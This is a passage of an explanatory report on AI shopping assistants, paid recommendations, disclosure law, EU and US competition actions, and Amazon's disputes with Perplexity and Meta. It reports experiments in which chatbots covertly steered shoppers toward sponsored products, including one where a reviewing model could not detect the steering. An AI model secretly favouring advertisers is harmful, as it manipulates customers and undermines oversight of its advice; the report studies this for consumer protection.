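This steering would be hard for an outsider to catch. Another model reviewed 20 of the steered conversations and judged every recommendation to be consistent with the shopper's answer. It could detect the steering only when it also checked whether the chatbot's question had covered the features that mattered. Steering through Amazon's paid suggested questions would be hard to catch for the same reason.

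### What have chatbots on the market been shown to do?

All these experiments used instructions that the researchers wrote, so they don't show that ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini favors advertisers in its ordinary answers. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT doesn't, and none of these studies contradicts that promise.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what ordinary shoppers see. The researchers collected 2,528 requests for buying advice that people had typed into chatbots. In September 2026, they put 117 of these, all about physical products, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search's AI Overviews. They submitted each request three times and analyzed 1,536 responses, including some from the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that companies use to build their own software.

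When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It called a product the "best" in 73% of such answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. These figures measure how confident ChatGPT sounds, not whether its advice is good or whether money influenced it. If a company ever sold places in its chatbot's answers, a confident personal recommendation would be valuable to advertisers.

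ChatGPT recommended products confidently but inconsistently. Of all the products it named in two answers to the same question, on average only 18% appeared in both. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. With this much variation, if a phone maker started advertising and its phone then appeared in one of ChatGPT's answers, that would be almost no evidence that the advertising was the cause. An auditor would have to ask the same question many times before and after the advertising began.

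The audit also gives a reason not to apply laboratory results directly to the chatbots people use. The researchers sent identical questions, moments apart, to ChatGPT's public website and to the version for developers. On average, the two answers had only 12% of their source websites in common. Researchers who test the developer version may therefore be testing something quite different from what shoppers get.

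The audit wasn't designed to detect the effect of payment. The researchers used ChatGPT without logging in, whereas OpenAI's original test showed ads only to logged-in users. They also had no answers from before the ads to compare with. By then OpenAI had extended ads to 31 European markets, and the researchers cite a finding that ads were most common when people asked for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions.

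On September 16, 2026, OpenAI began testing the ChatGPT feature that most resembles Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes the feature, "Sponsored Agents", which lets people click an ad in ChatGPT and chat with an agent that a business sponsors. OpenAI can keep its promise about ChatGPT's own answers while the advertiser's agent does the selling. People choose to open that chat and should know who sponsors the agent, so the closest comparison in Salvi and colleagues' study is the group that saw labels and a warning, where 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

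## What must an assistant disclose about paid recommendations?

A "Sponsored" label on a screen stays next to the product, but a spoken one lasts less than a second, and someone filling a kettle won't know they missed it.

A spoken label adds little time to an answer, though companies can also object to the added length. At about 150 words a minute, "This is a sponsored result" takes two seconds to say. If Alexa spends 12 seconds describing a backpack, the label makes its answer a sixth longer. Repeating the sentence for five products would get tedious, but a single word before each name would be enough.

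The position of the label matters more. If Alexa gives the price and delivery date first, the customer may say "order it now" before hearing that a brand paid for the suggestion. Putting the label first lets the customer take it into account and ask for something else.

### American law on results read aloud

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a practice is deceptive if it misleads even "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" and is material, which roughly means that it could affect what people buy.

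In 2002, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told search engines that they might be deceiving people if they didn't clearly distinguish ads from unpaid results. The staff updated this guidance in June 2013 because compliance had declined. According to iTnews' *US regulators tell Google to better identify paid ads*, the FTC complained that background shading was often too faint, especially on phones, and that some search engines had shrunk their labels or put one label in the corner of a group of ads.

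eWeek's *Google, Other Search Engines Put on Notice by FTC* sets out the test for a written label. It should state unambiguously that the result is advertising, be large enough to notice, and appear near the result or group of results it describes. For results that people hear, the FTC asked for an audio disclosure "of an adequate volume and cadence for ordinary listeners to hear and comprehend", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”*. So American regulators had asked for spoken ad labels a year before Amazon began selling the Echo.

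The FTC sent its letters to particular companies, but according to Search Engine Land, the guidance applies to anything that works like a search engine. Alexa ran a search when a customer asked for batteries, so the guidance very likely covered it. The guidance is only the FTC staff's interpretation of the existing ban on deception, so a company that ignores the guidance doesn't automatically break the law. The FTC would still have to show that the practice was deceptive.

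It is less clear whether Alexa could satisfy the FTC by saying "some of these results are sponsored" before it reads out a list. Listeners couldn't tell from that sentence which products are ads, so it has the same weakness as a label in the corner of a page. But the FTC also wrote to specialized search engines, such as those for shopping. Engle (2013), who was responsible for advertising practices at the agency, told them in the cover letter to distinguish ads from natural results "or otherwise make clear" that results were "based at least in part on payment by a third party". Amazon could argue that a general warning does that, but it would be a poor way to inform customers, who need to know whether the product they are about to order is sponsored.

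The guidance also covers payments made only to be included in recommendations. *FTC to Search Engines*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, cites the FTC's example of a social network that recommends restaurants. The network should mark as advertising anything it "included or prioritized" because a third party paid. Under Google's Shopping Actions program, only retailers that had agreed to pay Google could sell through Assistant. By the FTC's reasoning, Google should have told customers about the payments even if it ranked those retailers fairly.

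### European and British law

The European Union's main law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU. It lists practices that are always unfair, including showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A regulator doesn't need to prove that such a result misled anyone, which makes this rule easier to enforce than the American one.

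The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) requires online marketplaces and search engines to set out the main factors that determine how they rank businesses. It protects the merchants who depend on these platforms, and the EU later added a similar duty toward consumers. The duty should also apply to a voice assistant that searches a marketplace, since the customer is still using the marketplace, whether by speaking or typing.

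But the regulation leaves out online advertising and online retailers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Amazon is both a retailer and a marketplace, so the regulation covers the part of its business that connects outside merchants with customers. The regulation would not require a shop that sold only its own stock through a speaker to explain its ranking.

These explanations are also much less useful to a customer than a label. A customer can read that price, popularity and availability affect the ranking and still not know why Alexa offered them a particular backpack. And an Echo without a screen has no results page that could link to the explanation.

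The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label ads and explain the main factors behind their recommendations. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this ban applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive already covers. A retailer's chatbot may therefore fall under one law when it sells other companies' products and another when it sells the retailer's own.

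Britain kept a version of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* after it left the EU. On March 9, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report on AI agents and guidance for businesses that use them, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). An AI agent is software that can carry out tasks for someone, such as placing an order. The CMA says consumer law applies to an agent's conduct just as it does to an employee's.

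A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its global annual turnover, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. The CMA also warned about designs that serve commercial aims such as "conversion" (getting people to buy) and leave consumers with "worse personal outcomes". That concern covers more than undisclosed ads, because a shop can steer customers toward a bad purchase without taking money from an advertiser.

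The British guidance isn't binding, but Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* treats it as a clear sign of how the CMA will enforce the law. The CMA expects businesses to test their agents' output and step in when something goes wrong, and it won't accept technical complexity as an excuse.

### Three phone chargers

Suppose someone asks a shop's voice assistant for a phone charger. It offers one for $20, and the customer buys it. What the shop had to disclose depends on why it picked that charger.

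If the manufacturer paid for the recommendation, the law is fairly clear. American guidance calls for an audible disclosure, and EU law requires the shop to reveal the payment. The remaining arguments are about whether the customer could hear and understand the disclosure.

If the charger is the shop's own brand, no outside company has paid for the recommendation. The FTC's guidance on third-party payments and the EU's rule on paid rankings therefore don't seem to apply, even if the brand's name doesn't indicate who owns it. Competition law has separate rules on self-preferencing. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission used them against Google in July 2026, but a competition case doesn't mean the recommendation is labelled for the customer.

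The shop may also have picked the charger to make more money. It might keep $5 from the sale of this charger and $2 from an equally priced one with better reviews. Again, nobody has paid for the position, so the shop has nothing to label as an ad.

A supplier could exploit this gap by cutting its wholesale price by $3 on the condition that the assistant offers its charger first. This costs the supplier as much as paying $3 in advertising for each sale. A regulator could reasonably treat the discount as a payment for position. But the discount is much harder to call a payment if the supplier offers it without the condition and the shop's software then favors the charger because it is more profitable. An outsider who saw only the recommendation couldn't tell the two deals apart.

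The duty to explain ranking factors may not help either. A shop would have to disclose profit if it were one of the main ranking factors. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon used profit to judge changes to its search algorithm without adding it as a factor. A company that did this could leave profit out of its published list of factors, and the list would still be accurate.

A choice that is more profitable for the shop can also be good for the customer. A charger from a nearby warehouse, for example, costs the shop less to deliver and reaches the customer sooner. The OECD (2026) points out that any ranking that combines several features of a product involves a subjective decision about how much each should count. A shop can therefore usually find a reasonable justification for the weights that earn it the most.

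### When the assistant gives a reason

The general ban on deception can still apply to the own-brand and high-margin chargers if the assistant gives a misleading reason for offering them. In the survey by Dash and colleagues, most respondents thought "a top result" meant the first result, which it usually didn't, and more than half said they would be likely to buy a product described that way.

If a survey of American customers found the same, the FTC could start to build a case. Far more than "a significant minority" would have misunderstood "a top result", and it would probably have affected what they bought. Amazon could reply that the phrase is loose and that the product was somewhere near the top. That would be hard to argue for the products missing from the first page. The senators who asked Amazon to explain "Amazon's Choice" in 2019 had much the same concern.

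But a shop can avoid this risk by giving no reason at all. "I found a charger for $20" is true whether the shop picked the charger for its quality or its profit margin. Without a reason, the customer knows even less, but the shop has made no false claim. A ban on deception works best against companies that explain their recommendations, so it isn't enough on its own.

### The EU's plan for shopping agents

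On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which could cover some of these cases. The act would replace the 2005 directive and keep its substance, but would apply directly in all 27 member states. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in certain cross-border cases.

One section of the proposal covers software that can make contracts for consumers. When people first use such an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none, and they could change this choice at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, relays a law firm's view that the rules may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed instructions. The rules would still cover an agent whose user approved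 every order.

If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a purchase or had a conflict of interest, the agent would have to stop, disclose this and get the customer's confirmation, whatever the customer had chosen. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that this would apply to a retailer's own assistant and to independent agents that buy from many shops.

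If a customer has told a speaker to reorder dog food without asking, and a brand then pays to have its food suggested, the speaker would have to say something like "This brand pays us to suggest it. The bag costs 38 euros from PetShop. Should I order it?" This takes about eight seconds and is a small nuisance for the customer but a serious one for the company, which wanted the order to go through unnoticed.

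How often the agent has to ask the customer depends on what counts as a payment. The William Fry lawyers think an agent funded by commissions would have to ask every time, while one funded by subscriptions could buy freely because it has no conflict of interest. But Amazon takes a commission on almost everything that outside merchants sell in its store. If ordinary commissions count, Alexa would have to interrupt nearly every such order to ask. Otherwise, Amazon could charge merchants less for ads and more in commission without having to tell the customer.

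Recommending the own-brand charger is probably a conflict of interest, because the company giving the advice also owns the product. The William Fry lawyers say the proposal's introductory text mentions a merchant's product preferences as well as sponsored suggestions. Recommending the high-margin charger is less clearly a conflict, because a shop has some financial interest in every sale. If a rule treated every such interest as a conflict, customers would hear so many warnings that they would stop listening.

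The rules also cover only software that can complete a purchase. A chatbot that recommends a charger but leaves the customer to buy it elsewhere would fall under the ordinary rules on advertising, as would most of the advice people now get from chatbots. Another part of the proposal might help by extending the ban on manipulative interfaces to all businesses that deal with consumers online. A regulator could try to use this ban against a chatbot that disparages every unsponsored product, if a court accepts that the chatbot's wording is part of the interface's design.

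Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies opposed the Digital Fairness Act before the Commission had written it, arguing that existing EU law already dealt with the harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). They have a point about paid placements, such as the charger whose manufacturer paid for the spot. It is much harder to find an existing rule that would make a shop tell customers about its own brands or margins.

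Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, thinks the proposal fills a gap. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of comments by researchers, he listed shopping agents among the subjects that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's AI Act regulates. He had called for such rules in a 2025 paper and, according to Tamim's summary, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025), warned that the law would be out of date on arrival if it ignored agents. According to Dolejš, Busch sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents", and the Commission drew on his work, so he isn't a neutral judge of the proposal.

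Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, they welcomed much of the proposal but left open whether it would protect people who use AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the text, which would apply a year after it enters into force.

### Should an assistant have to be loyal?

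The William Fry lawyers describe the proposed conflict rule as a duty of loyalty, which is an agent's obligation to put the person it acts for first. Lawyers and trustees have similar duties. The description slightly overstates what the proposal requires. An assistant could recommend the worse charger as long as it disclosed the payment and the customer agreed, whereas a loyal adviser would normally recommend the better one.

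Disclosure may do little once the assistant has started to persuade. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who talked to a persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book even with labels on the screen. Asking for confirmation would at least make the customer stop, but the experiment did not test whether a pause helps.

Lawmakers could instead forbid payments from affecting advice. OpenAI already promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so at least one large company says it can follow such a rule. If OpenAI broke its promise, the FTC could treat that as deception, but OpenAI is free to withdraw the promise. A ban would apply to OpenAI even then, and also to Amazon, which has never made a similar promise for Alexa and openly mixes paid products into Alexa's suggestions.

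Banning paid recommendations could also lead shops to recommend their own brands more often, which the ban wouldn't cover. A shop that can no longer sell the first spot loses no advertising money by offering its own charger there.

A full duty of loyalty would avoid this problem because it depends on whether the recommendation serves the customer, not on who paid whom.

| Rule | A brand paid for the spot | The shop owns the brand | The shop earns a higher margin |
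|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose paid placement | Customer hears a label | No label | No label |
| Proposed EU rule for shopping agents | Customer hears about the payment and must confirm | Probably the same | Unclear |
| Ban on payment affecting advice | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Duty of loyalty | Allowed only if it serves the customer | Allowed only if it serves the customer | Allowed only if it serves the customer |

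One objection is that nobody can say which charger serves a customer best, since one person wants the cheapest and another wants a brand they know. The OECD's point about subjective weights applies to a ranking designed to serve the customer as much as to one designed to make the seller money. A court would struggle to decide whether ranking a charger second out of 50 was disloyal to the customer.

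The law could forbid a company to use advertising payments, brand ownership or profit margins when it chooses what to recommend. This narrower duty would be easier to apply than a duty to recommend the best product. The ban would also have to cover the tests the company uses to judge changes to its software, or profit could still influence recommendations through them. The company could still decide how much price and reviews should count.

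Retailers could also object that a shop's assistant is a salesperson, and nobody expects a salesperson to ignore what the shop earns. That is fair for a chatbot on a hotel's website. It is less convincing for a speaker that people also use for news and weather, especially if they ask it for the best product or tell it to buy without checking with them. The duty could apply only in those situations, and shops could sell as usual elsewhere.

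Someone also has to pay for the assistant. Alexa+ costs people without Prime $20 a month. If biased recommendations cost someone $2 a month in worse purchases, they would be better off with a free, slightly biased assistant than with an unbiased one at that price. But people can't choose sensibly unless they know roughly how much the bias costs them, and at present they have no way to find out.

Regulators would need access to a company's records to enforce even the narrower duty, because the picks alone don't reveal the reasons for them. They could also ask the company to test its assistant on the same few thousand requests under two conditions, once as normal and once with all information about payments, ownership and margins removed, and report how often the recommendation changed. Chatbots' answers vary, so the company would have to repeat each request several times under each condition.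 If the assistant recommended the shop's own charger 60% of the time as normal and 20% with the information removed, the company would need to explain the difference.

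## What have competition authorities and courts done about assistants owned by a shop?

Disclosure rules can make Amazon tell customers that a brand paid for a recommendation, but they don't give customers a choice of assistant. Competition law might, because it deals with companies that use market power to favor themselves or shut others out. Amazon sells goods, sells advertising to brands that compete with its own, and runs the assistant that recommends products. It also decides which other companies' assistants can access its store.

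Ordinary shops combine some of these roles. A supermarket sells its own jam and charges other jam makers for good shelf space, and customers who dislike the result can go to another supermarket. That choice offers less protection when a shop is so large that sellers can't do without it. Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign letter against Amazon, cites an estimate that the company accounts for 37.6% of American online sales. Few sellers could afford to leave, even if they thought Alexa treated their products unfairly.

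### An inquiry and a law in the European Union

The European Commission began investigating internet-connected consumer devices in 2020 and published its final report in January 2022. Companies complained about the cost of building a voice assistant, restrictions on using two assistants on one device, and deals that tied an assistant to other software. They also worried about having an assistant between them and their customers. If people order coffee through Alexa, Amazon learns what they drink and can decide which roaster they hear about.

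The inquiry collected evidence but ordered no changes, so it had no direct effect on what Alexa recommended. But it informed the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted later that year. The act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates along with particular services they run. These services can include virtual assistants.

On a designated service, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products more favorably than similar ones from other companies. The act's definition of ranking covers cases where the customer gets only one result, so a gatekeeper can't avoid the rule by having its assistant name a single product.

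When the European Commission designated the first gatekeepers in September 2023, it included Amazon's marketplace and advertising business, but not Alexa, Google Assistant or Siri. In 2024 it added Apple's iPad software and Booking.com, but no assistants. The duties written for virtual assistants apply only to those the Commission has designated.

Alexa might still fall under the ban through Amazon's marketplace. The definition of ranking applies whatever technology delivers the result, and a customer who asks Alexa for batteries is shopping in that marketplace. A battery maker could therefore argue that Amazon must treat the maker's batteries no worse in Alexa's spoken results than on the website. This argument seems good, but the Commission or a court would have to settle it.

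Even if the argument succeeded, the ban on self-preferencing would not stop Amazon from selling the first spot to another company's brand, such as Duracell. It could keep Alexa from favoring Amazon Basics for Amazon's benefit, though there is little evidence that the older Alexa did so.

The Commission's recent work on Amazon under the act has concerned its cloud business. Stan reported in June 2026 that the Commission was about to publish preliminary findings on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services (*The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*). Rules for those services would make it easier for business customers to switch provider, but they wouldn't affect which products an assistant offers.

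On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which isn't a competition law. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and OpenAI must now assess its risks, have it independently audited and give access to data. An auditor with that access might be able to check whether advertising affects the answers, but it is too soon to know whether anyone will.

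### Two lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission

In 2023 the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. According to Action Network, the FTC alleges, among other things, that Amazon penalizes sellers who charge less elsewhere, for example by suppressing their products in search results or removing prominent purchase options.

Suppose a lamp costs $30 on Amazon and $27 on the maker's own website. If Amazon pushes the lamp down in its search results, an assistant that relies on those results may never mention it. The maker can restore the lamp's position by raising the price on its own site to $30. Alexa may then recommend the lamp again, and $30 will be the lowest price available, but only because the maker has withdrawn its cheaper offer.

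Amazon could have an innocent reason for such a policy. Customers may stop trusting a shop's prices if it highlights an offer they could easily beat elsewhere. The policy is harder to defend if it mainly leads sellers to raise their prices on other sites.

On October 16, 2026, Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of the case. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported a dispute over whether to keep the trial in late March, after a California judge called a January start unrealistic for another case against Amazon. At the end of November, the trial date was still March 29, 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). A judge in Seattle will hear the case without a jury.

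The lawsuit has run for three years without a ruling on whether Amazon broke the law, and there is no sign that it has changed Alexa's recommendations. If the FTC wins, the judge could order Amazon to stop suppressing these sellers. Their products might then appear more often in Amazon's search results and in any assistant that uses those results.

At the end of August 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed another suit against Amazon. They allege that it secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices on its website, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

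An auctioneer can manipulate the price of an ad without changing which ad a shopper sees. In a common type of auction, a brand that bids $2 a click against a competitor's $1.50 wins and pays about $1.51. If the auctioneer secretly charged $1.90, the same brand would still win, but it would have to recover another 39 cents a click from its customers. So if the FTC is right, the main effect on shoppers may have been higher prices. The suit concerns ads on the website, but Amazon now uses the same campaigns to supply ads to its assistants.

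### Amazon's case against Perplexity

If Amazon's assistant gives biased advice, customers could use another company's assistant to shop in Amazon's store. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers one in its web browser, Comet. A customer can ask it to buy a lamp on Amazon, and it browses the store and places the order using the customer's own account.

Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud in November 2025, alleging that the company's Comet browser did not disclose when it was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also complained of problems measuring how often people saw its ads, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the search bar as agentic commerce heats up*.

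This second complaint is reasonable. If 1,000 people see an ad and 50 click on it, the click rate is 5%. If Comet loads the page another 250 times without clicking, the rate falls to 4%, and the seller may think the ad has got worse. Amazon could leave assistants' visits out of its figures, but only if the assistants identify themselves.

Perplexity answered that customers' login details stayed on their own computers. It also argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

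On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The court threw out the order on August 4.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, applies to whoever gains access without permission. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Comet takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the customer's computer to carry out on the site. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly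 with Amazon's, so the judges held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers and that Comet was only a tool.

The judges also worried that if using an unapproved assistant counted as hacking, ordinary customers could face criminal charges for asking software to buy their paper towels. This was one reason the court read the law narrowly, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

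Amazon had argued that it needed the order because Comet might not choose the best price or product. The court found this evidence weak and abstract. The same concern also applies to Amazon's own assistant, since people who compared Alexa's picks in India with the top result on Amazon's website usually preferred the website's product. A customer who gets a poor lamp through Comet can stop using it, and it isn't obvious why Amazon should decide that for them.

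MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court was weighing the effects of a temporary order in a hacking case, not a competition case, and it did not rule that a large shop must admit other companies' assistants.

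The ruling is also narrow because the court assessed only how likely Amazon was to win, and it could have decided differently if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly. An assistant that browses from its maker's servers may therefore get less protection than Comet, even if the customer gives it the same instruction and doesn't know where the software runs.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the appeal. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

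The rulings kept another source of recommendations available inside Amazon's store, without changing what Alexa recommends. That source is probably more useful to a dissatisfied customer than a small change to Alexa's ranking would have been, but the customer has to install Comet to use it.

### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate access to its store through its terms of service. On September 21, 2026, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so a false statement about that could reopen the question of who was responsible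 for the access.

Amazon could use contract law to get much of what it failed to get under the hacking law. Customers agree to Amazon's terms when they use the store, and those terms forbid unauthorized AI agents. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the blog's host, Eric, raises the possibility that Amazon might bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. He thinks it would be bad if people had to research a site's terms before every visit. But he also sees the case for enforcing a site's clear refusal, since websites need a way to fend off hostile software.

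Amazon would be unwise to sue customers for breaking its terms when they buy lamps, but a warning may be enough to make most of them stop.

### The block on Muse

Amazon used such a warning against Meta, which had just launched Muse, an AI agent that can shop for people. Meta had declined Amazon's request to exclude Amazon from the agent. On the evening of September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

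Amazon said its reasons were that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that it keeps whatever users share in secure storage.

Both companies could be right about the passwords. Software can use a stored password without showing it to Meta's staff, but the password is still outside the customer's control. Amazon's concern about security is legitimate because thieves who broke into that storage might be able to place orders in thousands of accounts, and Amazon would then have to deal with the customers who wanted refunds.

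Amazon's complaint about customer experience is less convincing. Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalization on its pages and show people products without considering their history. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had said on an earlier earnings call that agents often got prices and delivery estimates wrong, eMarketer reported. These are good reasons to prefer Alexa, but if Alexa is better, Amazon has less need to block outside agents. Jassy also said in October 2026 that few people did much shopping through them yet.

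Amazon may also be causing some of the errors. eMarketer's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy* notes that Amazon has blocked the software ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites. A chatbot that can't access Amazon's current prices is more likely to give old ones. This doesn't explain mistakes by Comet, which has access to the same page as the customer.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, also said that an app which shops at another company's store should "operate openly" and accept that company's refusal to take part. She compared such apps to food delivery services, which take orders for restaurants. A restaurant can have good reasons to refuse a delivery service, such as its food arriving cold.

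But Amazon's own shopping agent did not follow Hendrickson's rule, which would have required Amazon to ask sellers before ordering from them. The agent's "Buy For Me" feature lets Amazon's customers order from other companies' websites. Sarah Burzio owns a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. Around Christmas 2025, she discovered that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders with her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). She was glad to have the customers until people started complaining.

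Of these actions, Amazon's block on Muse has most clearly changed what an assistant can do for shoppers. If Amazon has the best price for a pair of headphones, Muse can no longer buy them there. Amazon imposed the block without a ruling by a court or regulator, and it affected a competitor's assistant rather than Amazon's own. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

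### The advertising that an agent can skip

Critics suspect that Amazon is protecting its ads. The Next Web writes that if someone else's agent does the comparing and clicking, "the sponsored slot loses its target". A person who searches for headphones sees the sponsored placements at the top of the page and may click on one, but an outside agent can skip them and report only the pair it ranks highest.

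Marketplace Pulse reports that sellers paid $68.62 billion for ads in Amazon's search in 2025. That figure probably includes ads outside search, because it is close to the total advertising revenue Amazon reported for the twelve months to March 2026. As a rough estimate, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion a year if outside agents took over 5% of the shopping behind that revenue and ignored every ad.

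Agents haven't yet caused losses on that scale. Amazon's advertising grew more slowly than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, but Jassy said outside agents were not the reason, according to Constantin. If he is right that few people use them for shopping, they can't have had much effect. Amazon may be acting before its customers get used to shopping through someone else's software.

Blocking Muse helps Amazon prevent both stolen passwords and lost advertising, and the company may be worried about both, so this evidence doesn't prove that its security concerns are a pretext. Amazon's motives would be easier to judge if it published the conditions an agent must meet, such as identifying itself and passing a security test, and promised to admit every agent that met them. If it still refused an agent that met them, security would no longer explain the refusal.

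### Would another company's assistant give better advice?

An outside assistant would avoid some of Alexa's conflicts of interest. Perplexity doesn't own Amazon Basics, and it isn't paid when a seller buys a sponsored placement on Amazon. Comet can also search other shops, so in the lamp example it could find the $27 offer on the maker's website, which an assistant confined to Amazon's store couldn't recommend.

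An agent like Comet can ignore ads, but Amazon's ads may still influence what it picks, because it chooses from screenshots of the page that include sponsored placements. If the software gives too much weight to whatever is at the top, it could pick an advertised product, much as a hurried customer would.

The company behind the agent also has to earn money. Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising and says shopping is already the most common use of Muse, so it will probably try to earn money from Muse eventually. ChatGPT carries ads, and Google is preparing to put them in Gemini. A customer who leaves Alexa for ChatGPT may still see ads from Amazon, which advertises there to bring shoppers back to its own store.

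Agreements between shops and agents could create new conflicts of interest. Jassy expects Amazon to work with outside agents eventually, but Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, lists how they would pay each other as an unanswered question. If Amazon paid Meta 4% of each sale made through Muse and another shop paid nothing, Meta would earn $8 when a customer bought $200 headphones at Amazon and nothing when they bought the same pair at the other shop, even if it cost $190 there. Amazon could also admit agents only if they pass on its sponsored placements. Customers would then hear the ads they had hoped to avoid from an assistant they had reason to think was independent.

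A subscription would reduce the company's need for such payments, but the company could still take them. Disclosure rules would therefore matter just as much for Muse or Comet as for Alexa.

Competition between assistants could still help if customers could tell which one gave better advice. The ebook experiment suggests that they often can't, since fewer than a quarter of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. So an assistant that favors sponsors without telling users might not lose many of them to one that gives more honest advice.

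A customer with two assistants can at least compare them. Someone buying an $800 laptop could ask both Alexa and Comet, and look more closely if their recommendations differ. Hardly anyone will do this for dish soap, but a poor choice there costs very little. If Amazon can keep every other assistant out of its store, customers lose a useful check on Alexa's advice about expensive purchases.
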